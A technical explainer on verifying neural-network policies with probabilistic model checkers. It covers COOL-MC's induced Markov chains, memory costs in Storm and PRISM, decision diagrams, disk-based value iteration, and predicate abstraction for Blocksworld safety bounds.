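By default, Storm keeps an explicit list of all transitions in memory. The website of Storm calls this the sparse engine and describes it as the program's main engine. Its memory use is roughly proportional to the number of transitions, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). Each entry needs at least a probability and the number of the next state. At eight bytes for each of the two, an entry takes 16 bytes, so a rough estimate for the full platelet model is

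20,369,593 × 16 bytes ≈ 326 MB.

The same estimate gives 0.67 MB for the chain under the trained policy, which has 41,987 transitions. A program that stores state numbers in fewer bytes needs a little less memory. Stan, a statistics language that stores sparse matrices in a similar way, uses about 12 bytes per entry, according to its manual.

The real requirement is considerably higher, because the program must also store which states it has already found and needs working space for the calculation. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the tool, gives measurements from a laptop with 8 GB of memory, for a model in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. The laptop could handle a chain with 52 million transitions but not one with 89 million. Dividing 8 GB by these numbers gives about 150 and 90 bytes per transition, so 100 bytes is a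 plausible guess for the whole process, although other software must have taken up some of the memory.

Even at 100 bytes per transition, the full platelet model would need only about 2 GB. Gross's machine had 16 GB, and Gross solved the full model on it. The platelet study therefore demonstrates a large saving, but exact checking didn't run out of memory. It might have for a store with 60 units. If the transitions grew 25-fold along with the stocks, the list of transitions alone would take about 8 GB, and the whole process would take several times that. Counting pools separately would bring the list alone to at least 235 GB.

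Storm did run out of memory on the obstacle model, whose full MDP has 118,595,768 transitions on a 10 × 10 grid, when run on the 8 GB laptop. After Gross and colleagues fixed a policy, 29,256,683 transitions remained, and Storm could compute that the agent would take about 471 steps on average to hit an obstacle. Running out of memory is fairly common. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes a test on 96 standard benchmark problems, with 12 GB of memory and half an hour for each. The sparse engine solved 73 problems, ran out of memory on 16, ran out of time on only 3 and gave wrong results on 4. Model checkers can also compress the list of transitions with decision diagrams or move it to disk, but fixing the policy removes most of the list before the program has to store it.

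### Building the chain state by state

COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain by querying the network in each state it reaches and adding only the successors of the chosen action. It skips states that are already in the chain and doesn't explore beyond states that determine whether the property holds, such as an empty store. When it finds no new states, it passes the chain to Storm.

Suppose that on Monday the blood bank has four units that expire tonight and six units with three days left. The store has room for 20 more, so there are 21 possible orders, from 0 to 20 units. Demand can also take 21 values, but many of them have the same effect. If patients need four units or fewer, all six newer units remain, because any unused older ones expire. If patients need ten or more, none remain. The number of units left over can therefore take only seven values, from zero to six. In the full model,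 this Monday leads to 21 × 7 = 147 different states on Tuesday morning. If the network orders 12 units, the chain contains only the seven states with 12 fresh units in stock. The network again picks a single order in each of these states on Tuesday, so the difference multiplies from day to day.

Gross's chain has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, about 320 and 485 times fewer than the full model. The chain for a different property, the probability that the store is ever completely full, is slightly smaller because the construction stops at other states.

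COOL-MC only needs the network's output for each state, so the number of layers and neurons affects how long a query takes but not the size of the chain. This is an advantage over methods that encode the network itself in the model. However, the policy must be memoryless and choose from a finite list of actions. The tool also doesn't check that the PRISM model matches the network's training environment, which can be a separate program, so its probabilities apply to the PRISM model and not necessarily to that environment.

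### An empty store

Under the trained policy, the blood bank has a 2.9 per cent probability of running out within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day. If the risk stayed constant, the probability would be about 10 per cent over a year.

In Gross's model, the store "runs out" only when it has no units in stock, counting the morning's delivery. In the Monday example, a demand of 15 units would leave patients five units short, but the store would not count as empty because 12 fresh units arrive the next morning. The store can be empty only after a day without an order, typically a Saturday or Sunday. The 2.9 per cent therefore leaves out some shortages, and patients may go short considerably more often.

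Gross also computed a 1.5 per cent probability that the stock stays at five units or more until it drops to zero, so about half of the cases are sudden. Gross concludes that staff would get some advance notice in the other half. This may be too optimistic, because the formula excludes every run in which the stock fell below five at *any* earlier time, even if it had recovered weeks before. The share of cases without useful warning could be well above half.

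The chain covers only one policy's behaviour, so it can't show whether 2.9 per cent is a good result. Gross had to go back to the full model to find the lowest possible probability, which is about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, some 90 million times lower.

Part of the gap arises because the network learned to minimise a penalty that counts each unit of unmet demand five times as much as an expired unit, while the policy that gives 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ only minimises the probability of an empty store, regardless of waste. The lowest possible probability of a completely full store, which Gross uses as a sign of potential waste, is exactly 0, compared with 1.1 per cent for the trained policy, but a blood bank could achieve 0 by never ordering anything. Finding how low both probabilities can be under a single policy would take a multi-objective query, which again needs the full model.

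Still, the network's result looks poor. Weekend demand averages only five units, and units ordered on Friday can be used until Wednesday, so a somewhat larger Friday order would probably cause little waste. Another of Gross's experiments points to the same weakness. Rebuilding a chain of 5,000 states takes little computation, so Gross disconnected the network's inputs one at a time and repeated the verification. Removing the number of freshest units raised the probability of an empty store more than elevenfold, to about a third, while removing the day of the week lowered it slightly. The network evidently hadn't learned to make good use of the day of the week, the only input that could indicate a coming weekend.

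### When the saving shrinks

Fixing the policy removes the branches that come from choosing an action but not those that come from chance. In the obstacle model, most of the variety in states comes from chance, because the two obstacles move randomly whatever the agent does. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent and the two obstacles each have 100 possible positions, so the chain has 100³ = 1,000,000 states. The full MDP has 1,077,628, so fixing the policy mainly reduces the number of transitions, of which about a quarter remain. On an n × n grid the chain grows with n⁶, so adding one row and one column increased it from 1 million to 1.77 million states.

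Starting from many different states has a similar effect. In the sepsis study, Gross started the model from an artificial state that leads to the patients' various conditions with the frequencies seen at admission, so that the results would apply to the whole patient population. The chain kept all 717 states of the full model and 35,045 of its 112,821 transitions.

Randomised policies can remove the saving in states altogether. Many training algorithms produce a network that assigns a probability to each action, and often no action gets a probability of zero. Originally, COOL-MC turned such a network into a deterministic policy by always taking the most likely action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) instead followed every action with a positive probability. In all their examples, the chain then had as many states as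 the full MDP:

| Model | Policy | States, full | States, chain | Transitions, full | Transitions, chain | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets | deterministic | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 | 0.2% |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 | deterministic | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 25% |
| Sepsis | deterministic | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 | 31% |
| Obstacles, smaller grid | randomised | 15,625 | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 892,165 | 58% |

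With the most likely actions only, the chain in the last row would have had 625 states. But ignoring the other actions can give a badly wrong answer. In a model based on the video game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the most likely actions never lead to a collision, but the actual randomised policy collides with probability 1. Even a small chance of a wrong move is enough, because it recurs throughout a run with no time limit. The platelet network was trained with PPO, an algorithm that normally produces randomised policies, but the 2.9 per cent is for a version with one fixed order per state. A blood bank that drew its orders at random from the network's output could have a different risk.

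The chain can also take longer to build than the full model, because the tool has to query the network in every state. For the smaller obstacle grid, Gross and Spieker needed 1,325 seconds with the randomised policy and 2 seconds for the full MDP without a network. When the full model fits into memory, the reason to build the chain is to learn about the particular policy.

Imprecise sensors are a milder case. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. Gross and colleagues let the policy take any action it would choose at one of these levels. This leaves some choices open, so the model is still an MDP, though smaller than the original, and Storm returns best-case and worst-case probabilities instead of a single probability.

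### Other kinds of policies

For sepsis, the full model was small enough to compute the survival rate under the best policy, 87.5 per cent, and under the worst, 63.3 per cent. The trained network reached 87.5 per cent, but Gross had first trained it to imitate an optimal policy from the model checker and then, during further training, replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Both steps are possible only if the full model fits into memory.

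The verification was still useful because it showed which inputs the network relies on, which a survival rate alone would not. In 93.4 per cent of the states, the most important of the network's 47 inputs was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose and makes little use of the patient's condition, which could fail for patients unlike those in the data. The benchmark's creators also warn against drawing any medical conclusions from it.

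The policy can also be a language model, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025). For each state, their program writes a prompt that describes the task and the current situation, then reads the action from the model's answer. If the answer contains no valid action, the program uses a default action. Gross et al. fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, because the method requires one action per state.

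The five models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models. On a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice, four of them fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but its chain had only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so it never reached the goal either. In a taxi task, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel.

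Time is the bottleneck here. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the ice grid, or about 15 minutes per state. In a stock-trading task, it hit the five-hour time limit. At the same speed, the 5,209 states of the platelet chain would take about 54 days, even though, by the earlier estimate, the finished chain would fit into less than a megabyte.

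If a language model writes the weights of a small network instead, its slow computation happens only once, and verification is as fast as for any other network of that size. In the study on weight-space programming, Gross had two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write networks for three tasks. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt, without feedback from the model checker. The tasks were small, with at most 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Even with networks this small, 40 of 95 answers across all experiments had the wrong shape, mostly because a matrix had one or two rows too many or too few.

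Two of the networks for a taxi task chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of the states, yet they completed both required jobs with certainty because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. Gross then checked all six taxi networks, each certain to complete two jobs, on a version with three. Four completed the third job with certainty and two never did. The chains for the two-job task ended with the second delivery, so they contained none of the states in which the two networks failed the third job.

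## Wireless networks and other large models: compressing the model or moving it to disk

Finding the best possible policy or a Pareto front requires the full model, even if a trained policy visits few of its states. The full model of one wireless network has 2.2 billion states. Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, checked it on a computer with 8 GB of memory by keeping the model on a hard disk. PRISM uses the older approach of compressing the model until it fits into memory.

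The model has so many states because it includes time. Two stations share a radio channel, and after a collision each waits for a random time before trying again. The model represents time in microseconds, and a transmission can last 15,717 microseconds, so thousands of states may differ only in a clock value. Earlier analyses scaled down the protocol's times to keep the model small, but Hartmanns and Hermanns used the real times.

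### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a function of yes-or-no variables and keeps only one copy of parts that are identical. Suppose a system has three devices and fails if at least two are broken. A full table has eight rows, one for each combination. The diagram has four nodes:

| Node | Device | If it works | If it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | go to B | go to C |
| B | 2 | system runs | go to D |
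| C | 2 | go to D | system fails |
| D | 3 | system runs | system fails |

Both B and C lead to D, because once exactly one of the first two devices is broken, it doesn't matter which. The saving grows with the number of devices. With 20 devices, the table has 1,048,576 rows and the diagram has 38 nodes, at most two per device.

To store the transitions of an MDP, a model checker uses a multi-terminal diagram, which ends in numbers instead of yes or no. The diagram takes a state, an action and a next state, and returns the probability of that transition. For the orchard game from the first section, Volk and colleagues show that Storm needs 88 nodes for the 22,469 states and 946 nodes for the 44,954 transitions.

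The compression depends on the order of the variables. The PRISM manual page *Computation engines* lists this order among the factors that affect performance. Suppose a ten-bit counter keeps its value during a transition, so the diagram has to compare the old value with the new one. If each old bit comes just before the matching new bit, 30 nodes are enough. If all ten old bits come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 old values, for a total of 3,069 nodes.

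### Why the values don't compress

Value iteration also needs a number for every state, and these numbers repeat much less often than the transition probabilities. Hahn and Hartmanns (2020) illustrate this with a seven-state model in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*. A computer joins a network and picks one of 256 addresses at random, 32 of which already belong to other computers. If the address is taken, the computer checks for the conflict up to four times, and each check fails with probability 0.2 because a message gets lost. The computer picks a new address if a check succeeds, and keeps the taken one if all four fail.

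The table shows the first five rounds of value iteration for the probability of ending up with a free address. It omits the two final states, whose values are always 1 and 0.

| Round | Start | 4 checks left | 3 checks left | 2 checks left | 1 check left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
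| 5 | 0.99225 | 0.9716 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.784 |

After two rounds, the four checking states have the same value, so a diagram could store it once. After five rounds, all seven states have different values, and a diagram would take more space than a plain list. The true values all differ too, because each additional check slightly raises the chance that the computer detects the conflict.

Calculating with diagrams is also slow. Kwiatkowska reports in *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* that the same calculations are often orders of magnitude faster on explicit matrices.

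PRISM's default is therefore a hybrid engine, which keeps the transitions in a diagram and the values in ordinary arrays. According to PRISM's documentation, these arrays set the memory limit, since the engine needs two to four of them, each with eight bytes per state. They take up 1.6 to 3.2 GB for 100 million states, but would need at least 35 GB for the wireless network. On a typical PC, the hybrid engine can handle 10 to 100 million states, about ten times as many as PRISM's engine with an explicit matrix. The engine that uses diagrams for everything has handled 10 to 100 billion states on some of PRISM's case studies, but its performance is hard to predict.

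Diagrams compress regular models well, and people tend to write regular models. A neural network's choices need not follow a simple pattern, so a diagram would probably compress the chain induced by a learned policy less well.

### One partition at a time

A magnetic disk reads a file quickly from front to back but is very slow at jumping around in it. Ordinary value iteration jumps around constantly, because a state's successors can be anywhere in the model. Hartmanns and Hermanns therefore divide the states into partitions small enough to load one at a time. The user assigns states to partitions with a formula over the model's variables, such as the number of the data packet that a protocol is currently sending.

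The program, mcsta, first builds the model partition by partition. When a transition leads into another partition, mcsta adds the target state to that partition's waiting list on disk. The target may not have a number yet, so mcsta records its position in the waiting list instead and replaces it with the real number on a later pass. It repeats the passes until no partition has new states. Value iteration then works as follows:

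1. Load the transitions and values of the last partition, along with the values of all partitions that its transitions lead to.
2. Update the values in this partition again and again until they have almost stopped changing.
3. Save them and do the same for the partition before it, and so on back to the first.
4. If any partition's values changed noticeably, start another round from the last partition.

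This works because value iteration converges whatever the order of the updates. Memory only has to hold one partition's transitions at a time, along with the values of that partition and its direct successors. Since mcsta reads and writes every file from front to back, it can also compress them, which made them up to ten times smaller without slowing the program down.

The number of rounds depends on how the partitions are connected. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1 and wins at 3, with one partition for position 1 and another for position 2. If each step raises the counter by one or ends the run in failure, with equal probability, position 2 has the value 1/2 and position 1 has the value 1/4. A single round from back to front finds both. If the counter goes down by one instead of failing, and loses only at 0, each value depends on the other. The value of position 1 is then 0.25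 after the first round, 0.3125 after the second and about 0.328 after the third, approaching 1/3. The values change by less than one part in a million only after eleven rounds, and every round reads both partitions from disk again.

### The 2015 measurements

Hartmanns and Hermanns compared the disk method with PRISM's two diagram-based engines on the same computer, with a twelve-hour limit. The table shows the total time and peak memory for some of their models.

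| Model | States (millions) | Largest partition (millions) | Disk | PRISM, hybrid | PRISM, diagrams only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 18.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 min, 0.2 GB | 80 min, 1.0 GB | wrong result |
| Ethernet | 133 | 33.0 | 21 min, 6.6 GB | 18 min, 3.6 GB | 22 min, 5.1 GB |
| Consensus protocol | 169 | 16.8 | 694 min, 6.9 GB | 261 min, 4.2 GB | 39 min, 0.4 GB |
| Wireless network | 718 | 11.5 | 186 min, 3.0 GB | out of memory | 720 min, 5.8 GB |
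| Wireless network | 2,187 | 15.1 | 533 min, 3.5 GB | out of memory | over 12 h |
| Ethernet | 2,596 | – | out of memory | out of memory | over 12 h |
| File transfer with deadline | 3,573 | 4.8 | under 8 h, 2 GB | out of memory | out of memory |

The disk method ran out of memory on the Ethernet model with 2.6 billion states but not on the file transfer model with 3.6 billion. The file transfer sends one data packet after another, so the packet number and the clock divide its states into 2,177 fairly small partitions. For Ethernet, Hartmanns and Hermanns used the total number of collisions, which divides the states unevenly. Even in the smaller Ethernet model, one of the 16 partitions contained a quarter of all states. They chose all the partitioning formulas by hand. Methods for finding good partitions automatically existed, but mcsta didn't include them, so a better formula might have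 made the larger Ethernet model fit in memory.

The consensus protocol caused the heaviest disk traffic. Its participants move a shared counter, similar to the second counter above, up and down at random until they agree, and the model is partitioned by its value. Value iteration took 660 of the 694 minutes, even though Hartmanns and Hermanns had relaxed the stopping threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 0.02. The diagrams compressed the same model very well. The disk method needed more than twelve hours for a slightly larger version, which PRISM finished in 50 minutes with 0.4 GB of memory.

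The disk method works best on models in which the partition number can only increase. In the smallest file-transfer model, the packet number never decreases, so one round is enough. mcsta took 1.7 minutes and 3.8 GB without the disk, and 2.3 minutes and 0.2 GB with it.

Deadlines have the same advantage because a clock only runs forwards. Hartmanns and Hermanns computed the probability that a file server's queue overflows before a deadline, using one partition per clock value. Doubling the deadline from 400 to 800 time units increased the number of states from 163 million to 336 million and the time for building the model from 20 to 44 minutes. The longer deadline also required more disk space, but memory use stayed at 0.3 GB.

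Run time also depends on the property being checked. On the Ethernet model with 133 million states, all three methods took about 20 minutes to compute a probability. Computing the shortest and longest expected time until all messages arrive took 36 minutes with the disk method and 638 minutes with the diagrams-only engine. PRISM's hybrid engine couldn't compute expected rewards at the time.

### Smaller models with the same answer

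Some methods reduce the number of states without affecting the result. Suppose ten machines each perform one step, and no machine influences another. Depending on the order, the system can pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, but partial order reduction explores only one order, which has 11 states. Confluence reduction similarly takes an internal step immediately if that step can't affect any of the other available choices. Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave identically. Volk and colleagues report that it removes 95 per cent of the states in the orchard game. This is plausible because the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable if the players only want to win, so up to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 states can become one. If the players also wanted to pick all the cherries, only the other three kinds would be interchangeable and at most six states could merge. Most algorithms for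 bisimulation minimisation have to build the full model first, so they save memory mainly in the calculation that follows.

### What Storm offers

Storm's documentation page *Engines* describes five ways of checking a model. The sparse engine uses an explicit matrix, and the dd engine uses decision diagrams throughout. The hybrid engine builds the model as a decision diagram but converts the parts needed for numerical work into an explicit matrix, which must fit in memory. It is therefore closer to PRISM's sparse engine than to PRISM's hybrid engine. The other two engines avoid building the complete model, one by exploring only the parts that matter most and the other by starting from a coarse approximation. Both can only compute reachability probabilities.

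Storm's *Releases* describes two more options. An automatic mode chooses an engine based on features of the model description, and a mode called dd-to-sparse converts a diagram into an explicit matrix, optionally after bisimulation minimisation. In the test on 96 benchmark problems, the automatic mode solved 84, the sparse engine 73 and the dd engine only 40, largely because the dd engine didn't support many of the problems.

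There are far fewer options for multi-objective queries. Storm implements them in the sparse engine, and dd-to-sparse can often use the same code. The explicit matrix must therefore fit into memory, although merging equivalent states beforehand can make it much smaller. Storm 1.12.0, released in March 2026, improved multi-objective checking, but neither its announcement nor that of version 1.13.0 in May mentions support in the other engines. The 2015 disk method computed single probabilities and expected rewards. It could in principle also handle weight vectors, since each one leads to an ordinary value iteration, but it would have to read the model from disk again for each vector.

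### Memory falls faster than time

Hahn and Hartmanns remove states from a Markov chain as soon as they are no longer needed, which can reduce memory use to almost nothing in suitable models. For example, the delivery robot that always chooses the street and then goes has a 0.4 probability of waiting at the crossing, 0.5 of delivering and 0.1 of getting stuck. To remove the crossing, the program divides the last two probabilities by their sum, 0.6, and connects the depot directly to "delivered" with probability 5/6 and to "stuck" with probability 1/6. This preserves the result and needs no value iteration.

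The program can remove a state from memory once it has explored all the states that lead to it. It looks up the number of these predecessors in a compact diagram built in an earlier pass. On a billion-state model of a chemical reaction, the program never held more than five states explicitly and used 25 MB of memory. It still took 5.2 hours because it had to visit every state. The states of this model form a simple line, so few other models would need so little memory.

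The disk method also has to process every state. Checking its largest model, which has 3.6 billion states, took almost eight hours and 30 GB of disk space. Adding three variables with ten values each could make the model a thousand times larger. At the same speed, checking it would take about eleven months and 30 TB of disk space.

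## Blocksworld: when the neural network is put inside the model

Storm and PRISM can't take a neural network as input. COOL-MC handles this by querying the network in each state, but a user can also write the network's arithmetic into the model. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, tried this with five model checkers, and almost every run exceeded its time or memory limit. They also developed a method that merges states into groups and analyses the network's choices for a whole group at once. It produced useful bounds for some small tasks and almost nothing for others.

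Most of the tasks come from Blocksworld, a standard test problem for planning programs in which a robot hand moves blocks between stacks and a table. A block sometimes accidentally drops onto the table, and the policy fails if too many blocks are there at once. The other tasks are an eight-tile sliding puzzle in which some positions are unsafe, and a transport problem in which a truck may drop a package whenever it loads more than one.

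### A worst case over choices and start states

The quantity of interest is the worst-case probability that the policy ever reaches an unsafe state. The policy fixes the action in every state, but the model may list several possible effects of that action without giving their probabilities, for instance because nobody knows how often a colleague moves a block. The start state can also vary, since the user only gives a condition that it must satisfy. A policy violates a bound of, say, 0.3 if its probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds 0.3 for at least one combination of a start state and choices among the possible effects.

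The number of start states varies widely between tasks. In an earlier version of these tasks, from Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann's *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, each block starts on the table or on a block with a higher number. This fixes the order within every stack, so a start state is determined by how the blocks are divided into stacks. Six blocks can be divided in 203 ways, but having every block on the table is unsafe, which leaves 202 start states. The eight-block task has 4,139 start states, and the truck task has more than 11.7 million.

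Plain simulation doesn't give a worst-case probability, because its result holds only for the probabilities assigned to the open choices. Suppose a run contains 20 open choices with two options each, and only one of the 2²⁰ combinations leads to an accident. The worst-case probability of an accident is 1, but a simulator that picks each option with equal probability produces an accident about once in a million runs.

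Drawing the start state at random hides problems in the same way. If one of 202 start states fails with probability 0.3 and the others never fail, the average is about 0.0015. Simulating each start state separately is easy when there are 202, but a thousand runs for each of the truck's start states would take 11.7 billion runs. Even then, with 99 per cent confidence intervals, up to about 117,000 of the intervals could be expected to miss the true value.

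### Writing the network into the model

Modelling languages have no command for applying a neural network, so Vinzent and colleagues wrote the network as a second component that runs alongside the blocks. Before each move, this component calculates the neurons' values in internal steps, and the blocks can move only once the output is ready.

A model checker treats every internal step as a transition to a new state. If the component calculated one neuron per step, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons would add at least 32 states for every state of the original task. Each of these states would also need more memory, because it has to store neuron values as well as block positions. Decision diagrams probably don't help much, because a neuron's value is a weighted sum of many inputs, and a diagram may need a separate branch for each partial sum.

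The five tools were Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET, which explores only part of a model. Vinzent and colleagues tried explicit storage, decision diagrams, mixtures of the two and a state-grouping method built into Storm, giving each run 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Storm's explicit engine solved one of the 32 instances, a six-block task with 16 neurons per hidden layer, in 180 seconds. The new method took less than 80 seconds on the same instance. All other attempts with the five tools ran out of time or memory. Storm failed even on every four-block task, so the six-block policy it could handle probably visits unusually few states.

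This was a hard test for tools not built for this purpose. Storm, PRISM and PET don't allow real-valued variables, so for these three Vinzent and colleagues rounded the network and stored its neuron values as integers. A rounded network can choose a different action when two outputs are nearly equal, so even Storm's one result is not guaranteed to hold for the original policy. The memory limit was also low, a quarter of what Gross's machine had for the platelet model.

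The comparison didn't include a tool such as COOL-MC, which queries the network one state at a time. The 2022 study tested a similar program, which ran the policy from every start state and stored all the states it reached. The program exceeded the 4 GB memory limit on all the block, puzzle and truck tasks. COOL-MC would probably have had difficulty staying within that limit too, although failed moves had different effects in the 2022 tasks.

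Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, had already seen a similar pattern with nuXmv, a model checker for systems without probabilities. With the network written into the model, nuXmv found a failing run for all six policies known to be unsafe, in three cases faster than the grouping method. But it never proved a policy safe, while the grouping method proved 14 safe. A proof of safety has to rule out every possible failing run, whereas finding one is enough to show that a policy is unsafe.

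### Grouping states by conditions

The grouping method is called policy predicate abstraction. A predicate is a condition on the state's variables, such as "at least two blocks are on the table". The method works as follows:

1. Put all states that satisfy the same conditions into one group. At first, the only condition is the one that defines an unsafe state.
2. Add a transition between groups if at least one state in the first group has such a transition under the policy.
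3. Compute the highest probability of reaching an unsafe group. Every real run is also possible in the grouped model, so this is an upper bound on the true probability. If it is within the permitted limit, the policy is safe.
4. Otherwise, check whether the failure can really happen. If it can, the policy is unsafe.
5. If it can't, add conditions that rule it out and start again.

Repeating these steps is known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

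In a made-up example, a robot puts loose blocks back onto a tower. Each quick move lowers the number t of loose blocks by one with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it knocks another block down and raises t by one. The run ends safely at t = 0, and t = 3 is unsafe. The robot starts with one loose block, and its network always chooses the quick move. The failure probability may be at most 0.05.

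The true value is easy to calculate. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure probabilities with one and two loose blocks, then p₁ = 0.1 · p₂ and p₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 · p₁. This gives p₁ = 1/91, or about 0.011. The method needs three rounds to find it:

| Round | Groups of values of t | Upper bound | Impossible path | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 2}, {3} | 1 | one bad move | t ≥ 2 |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | a good move, then two bad ones | t ≥ 1 |
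| 3 | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3} | 0.011 | – | – |

In round 1, the first group contains t = 2, from which a move leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in the group. The grouped model doesn't record which of the three states the robot is in, so it allows this transition to repeat until the robot fails, which makes the upper bound 1. The most probable path to failure is a single bad move, but a robot with one loose block can't reach t = 3 in one move. Reaching it requires t + 1 ≥ 3 before the move, so the program adds the condition t ≥ 2.

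In round 2, the most probable path consists of two bad moves. This path is possible, and its probability of 0.01 is still within the limit. The next path starts with a good move and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. It is impossible because the run ends after the good move, so the program adds t ≥ 1. The upper bound then falls from 1 to 0.011, which proves that the policy is safe.

Even a small risk per move can keep the upper bound at 1 until the groups are fine enough, because the runs have no time limit. In this example, every group ends up with a single state, so grouping doesn't make the model any smaller. The method helps when many differences between states don't matter. In the 2022 Blocksworld tasks, for example, some variables counted the cost of failed moves, and Vinzent and colleagues could prove policies safe without distinguishing any of these costs.

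Including the policy from the start can also make the proof much shorter. Suppose the network chose a slower, risk-free move whenever two blocks were loose. Only a quick move from t = 2 can lead to t = 3, so the upper bound would be 0 in the first round.

### Reasoning about the network

Step 2 takes the most computation. For each possible transition, a solver has to determine whether the group contains a state where the network chooses the given action and that action leads to the given groups. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, so it has two cases, and 32 hidden neurons have up to 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Specialised solvers such as Marabou, which the method uses, can rule out most combinations without trying each one.

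Each of these calls concerns a single decision and needs only one copy of the network. The alternative, searching for a whole failing run at once, needs a copy for every move. In the 2022 study, that approach could not handle runs longer than seven moves within 12 hours, except on a small racing task.

If there are too few conditions, the groups are large and the solver must consider a wide range of inputs in each call. But each added condition can double the number of groups, and Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 conditions.

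### Four kinds of false alarm

When the upper bound is too high, the program collects paths to failure, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the permitted limit. This apparent failure can be spurious, meaning that it exists only in the grouped model, for four reasons:

| | Because of the model | Because of the network |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | No run can follow it under any policy. | The network chooses a different action somewhere along the way. |
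| Several paths together | They are not all possible from the same start state. | They could share a start state, but not with the actions that the network chooses. |

Both impossible paths in the example were of the first kind. For the second kind, suppose the network makes a quick move with two loose blocks if the tower has five blocks, but not if it has three. The grouped model merges the two cases and allows a quick move, although in real runs the tower always has three blocks when two are loose. The program then adds a condition that separates the two states, such as "the tower has fewer than five blocks". This condition may not match the network's decision boundary, but it is simple enough for the solver.

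A failure can consist of several paths only when probabilities are involved. Suppose the limit is 0.05. A path with probability 0.04 from one start state and a path with probability 0.03 from another add up to 0.07, which exceeds the limit, although neither start state violates it on its own. The program therefore splits the start states into smaller groups.

Checking several paths against the network is difficult because few solvers can search for the best combination of paths and analyse a neural network at the same time. Vinzent and colleagues use a simpler test that can misclassify a real failure as spurious. Such an error slows the method but doesn't lead to a wrong verdict, because the program then only makes the groups finer. Since there are finitely many states, the method always ends with a correct answer if it has enough time and memory.

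Paths that pass all the checks also give a lower bound on the worst-case probability. The program can therefore search for that probability instead of testing a single limit. It starts with a limit of 0, raises it in steps of 0.05 whenever it finds a real violation, and stops when the lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

### Results on 32 instances

The method finished on 16 of the 32 instances. These are some of the results for the different tasks, with block policies that ignore the cost of moves:

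| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Only possible moves allowed | Worst-case failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 16 | yes | 0.41 to 0.65 | hit a limit |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 16 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 79 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |
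| Truck | 16 | no | 0.1 to 1 | hit a limit |

Ten of the 16 finished instances had a failure probability of at least 0.95. This is a clear reason to reject a policy, but it is weak evidence of how good the abstraction is, since an upper bound of 1 is true of any policy. The other six had narrow intervals, such as 0.27 to 0.30. Ten of the unfinished instances ended with an interval of 0.1 to 1, so those policies fail at least one time in ten from some start state and might fail every time.

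A safety guarantee requires an upper bound below 1, and the method found such a bound for only nine of the 32 instances, counting three that didn't finish. Eight of the nine had four blocks and one had six. The lowest upper bound was 0.19, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could confirm a failure probability of 1 per cent or less for a network of this size.

Larger networks made the grouped model slower to build. For the four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, building it took nearly all of the 2.1-hour run. On six other instances, the program spent more than half its time checking possible failures. The number of paths was often the problem. On eight instances, the program collected more than 10,000 paths because each was so unlikely that it took a huge number to exceed the probability limit.

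Some policies used a filter that limits the network to moves that are possible in the current state. Without it, a run stops when the network picks an impossible move. The filter makes training easier but verification much harder, and nine of the 13 instances with a filter didn't finish. Verifying the smallest four-block policy took 18 seconds without the filter and exceeded the limits with it.

Testing a single limit on the failure probability is sometimes faster than searching for the probability itself. For another four-block policy, the test took 399 seconds to confirm that the probability was at most 0.5, while the search took 1,145 seconds to reach the same conclusion. When the limit is close to the true value, the two usually take about the same time.

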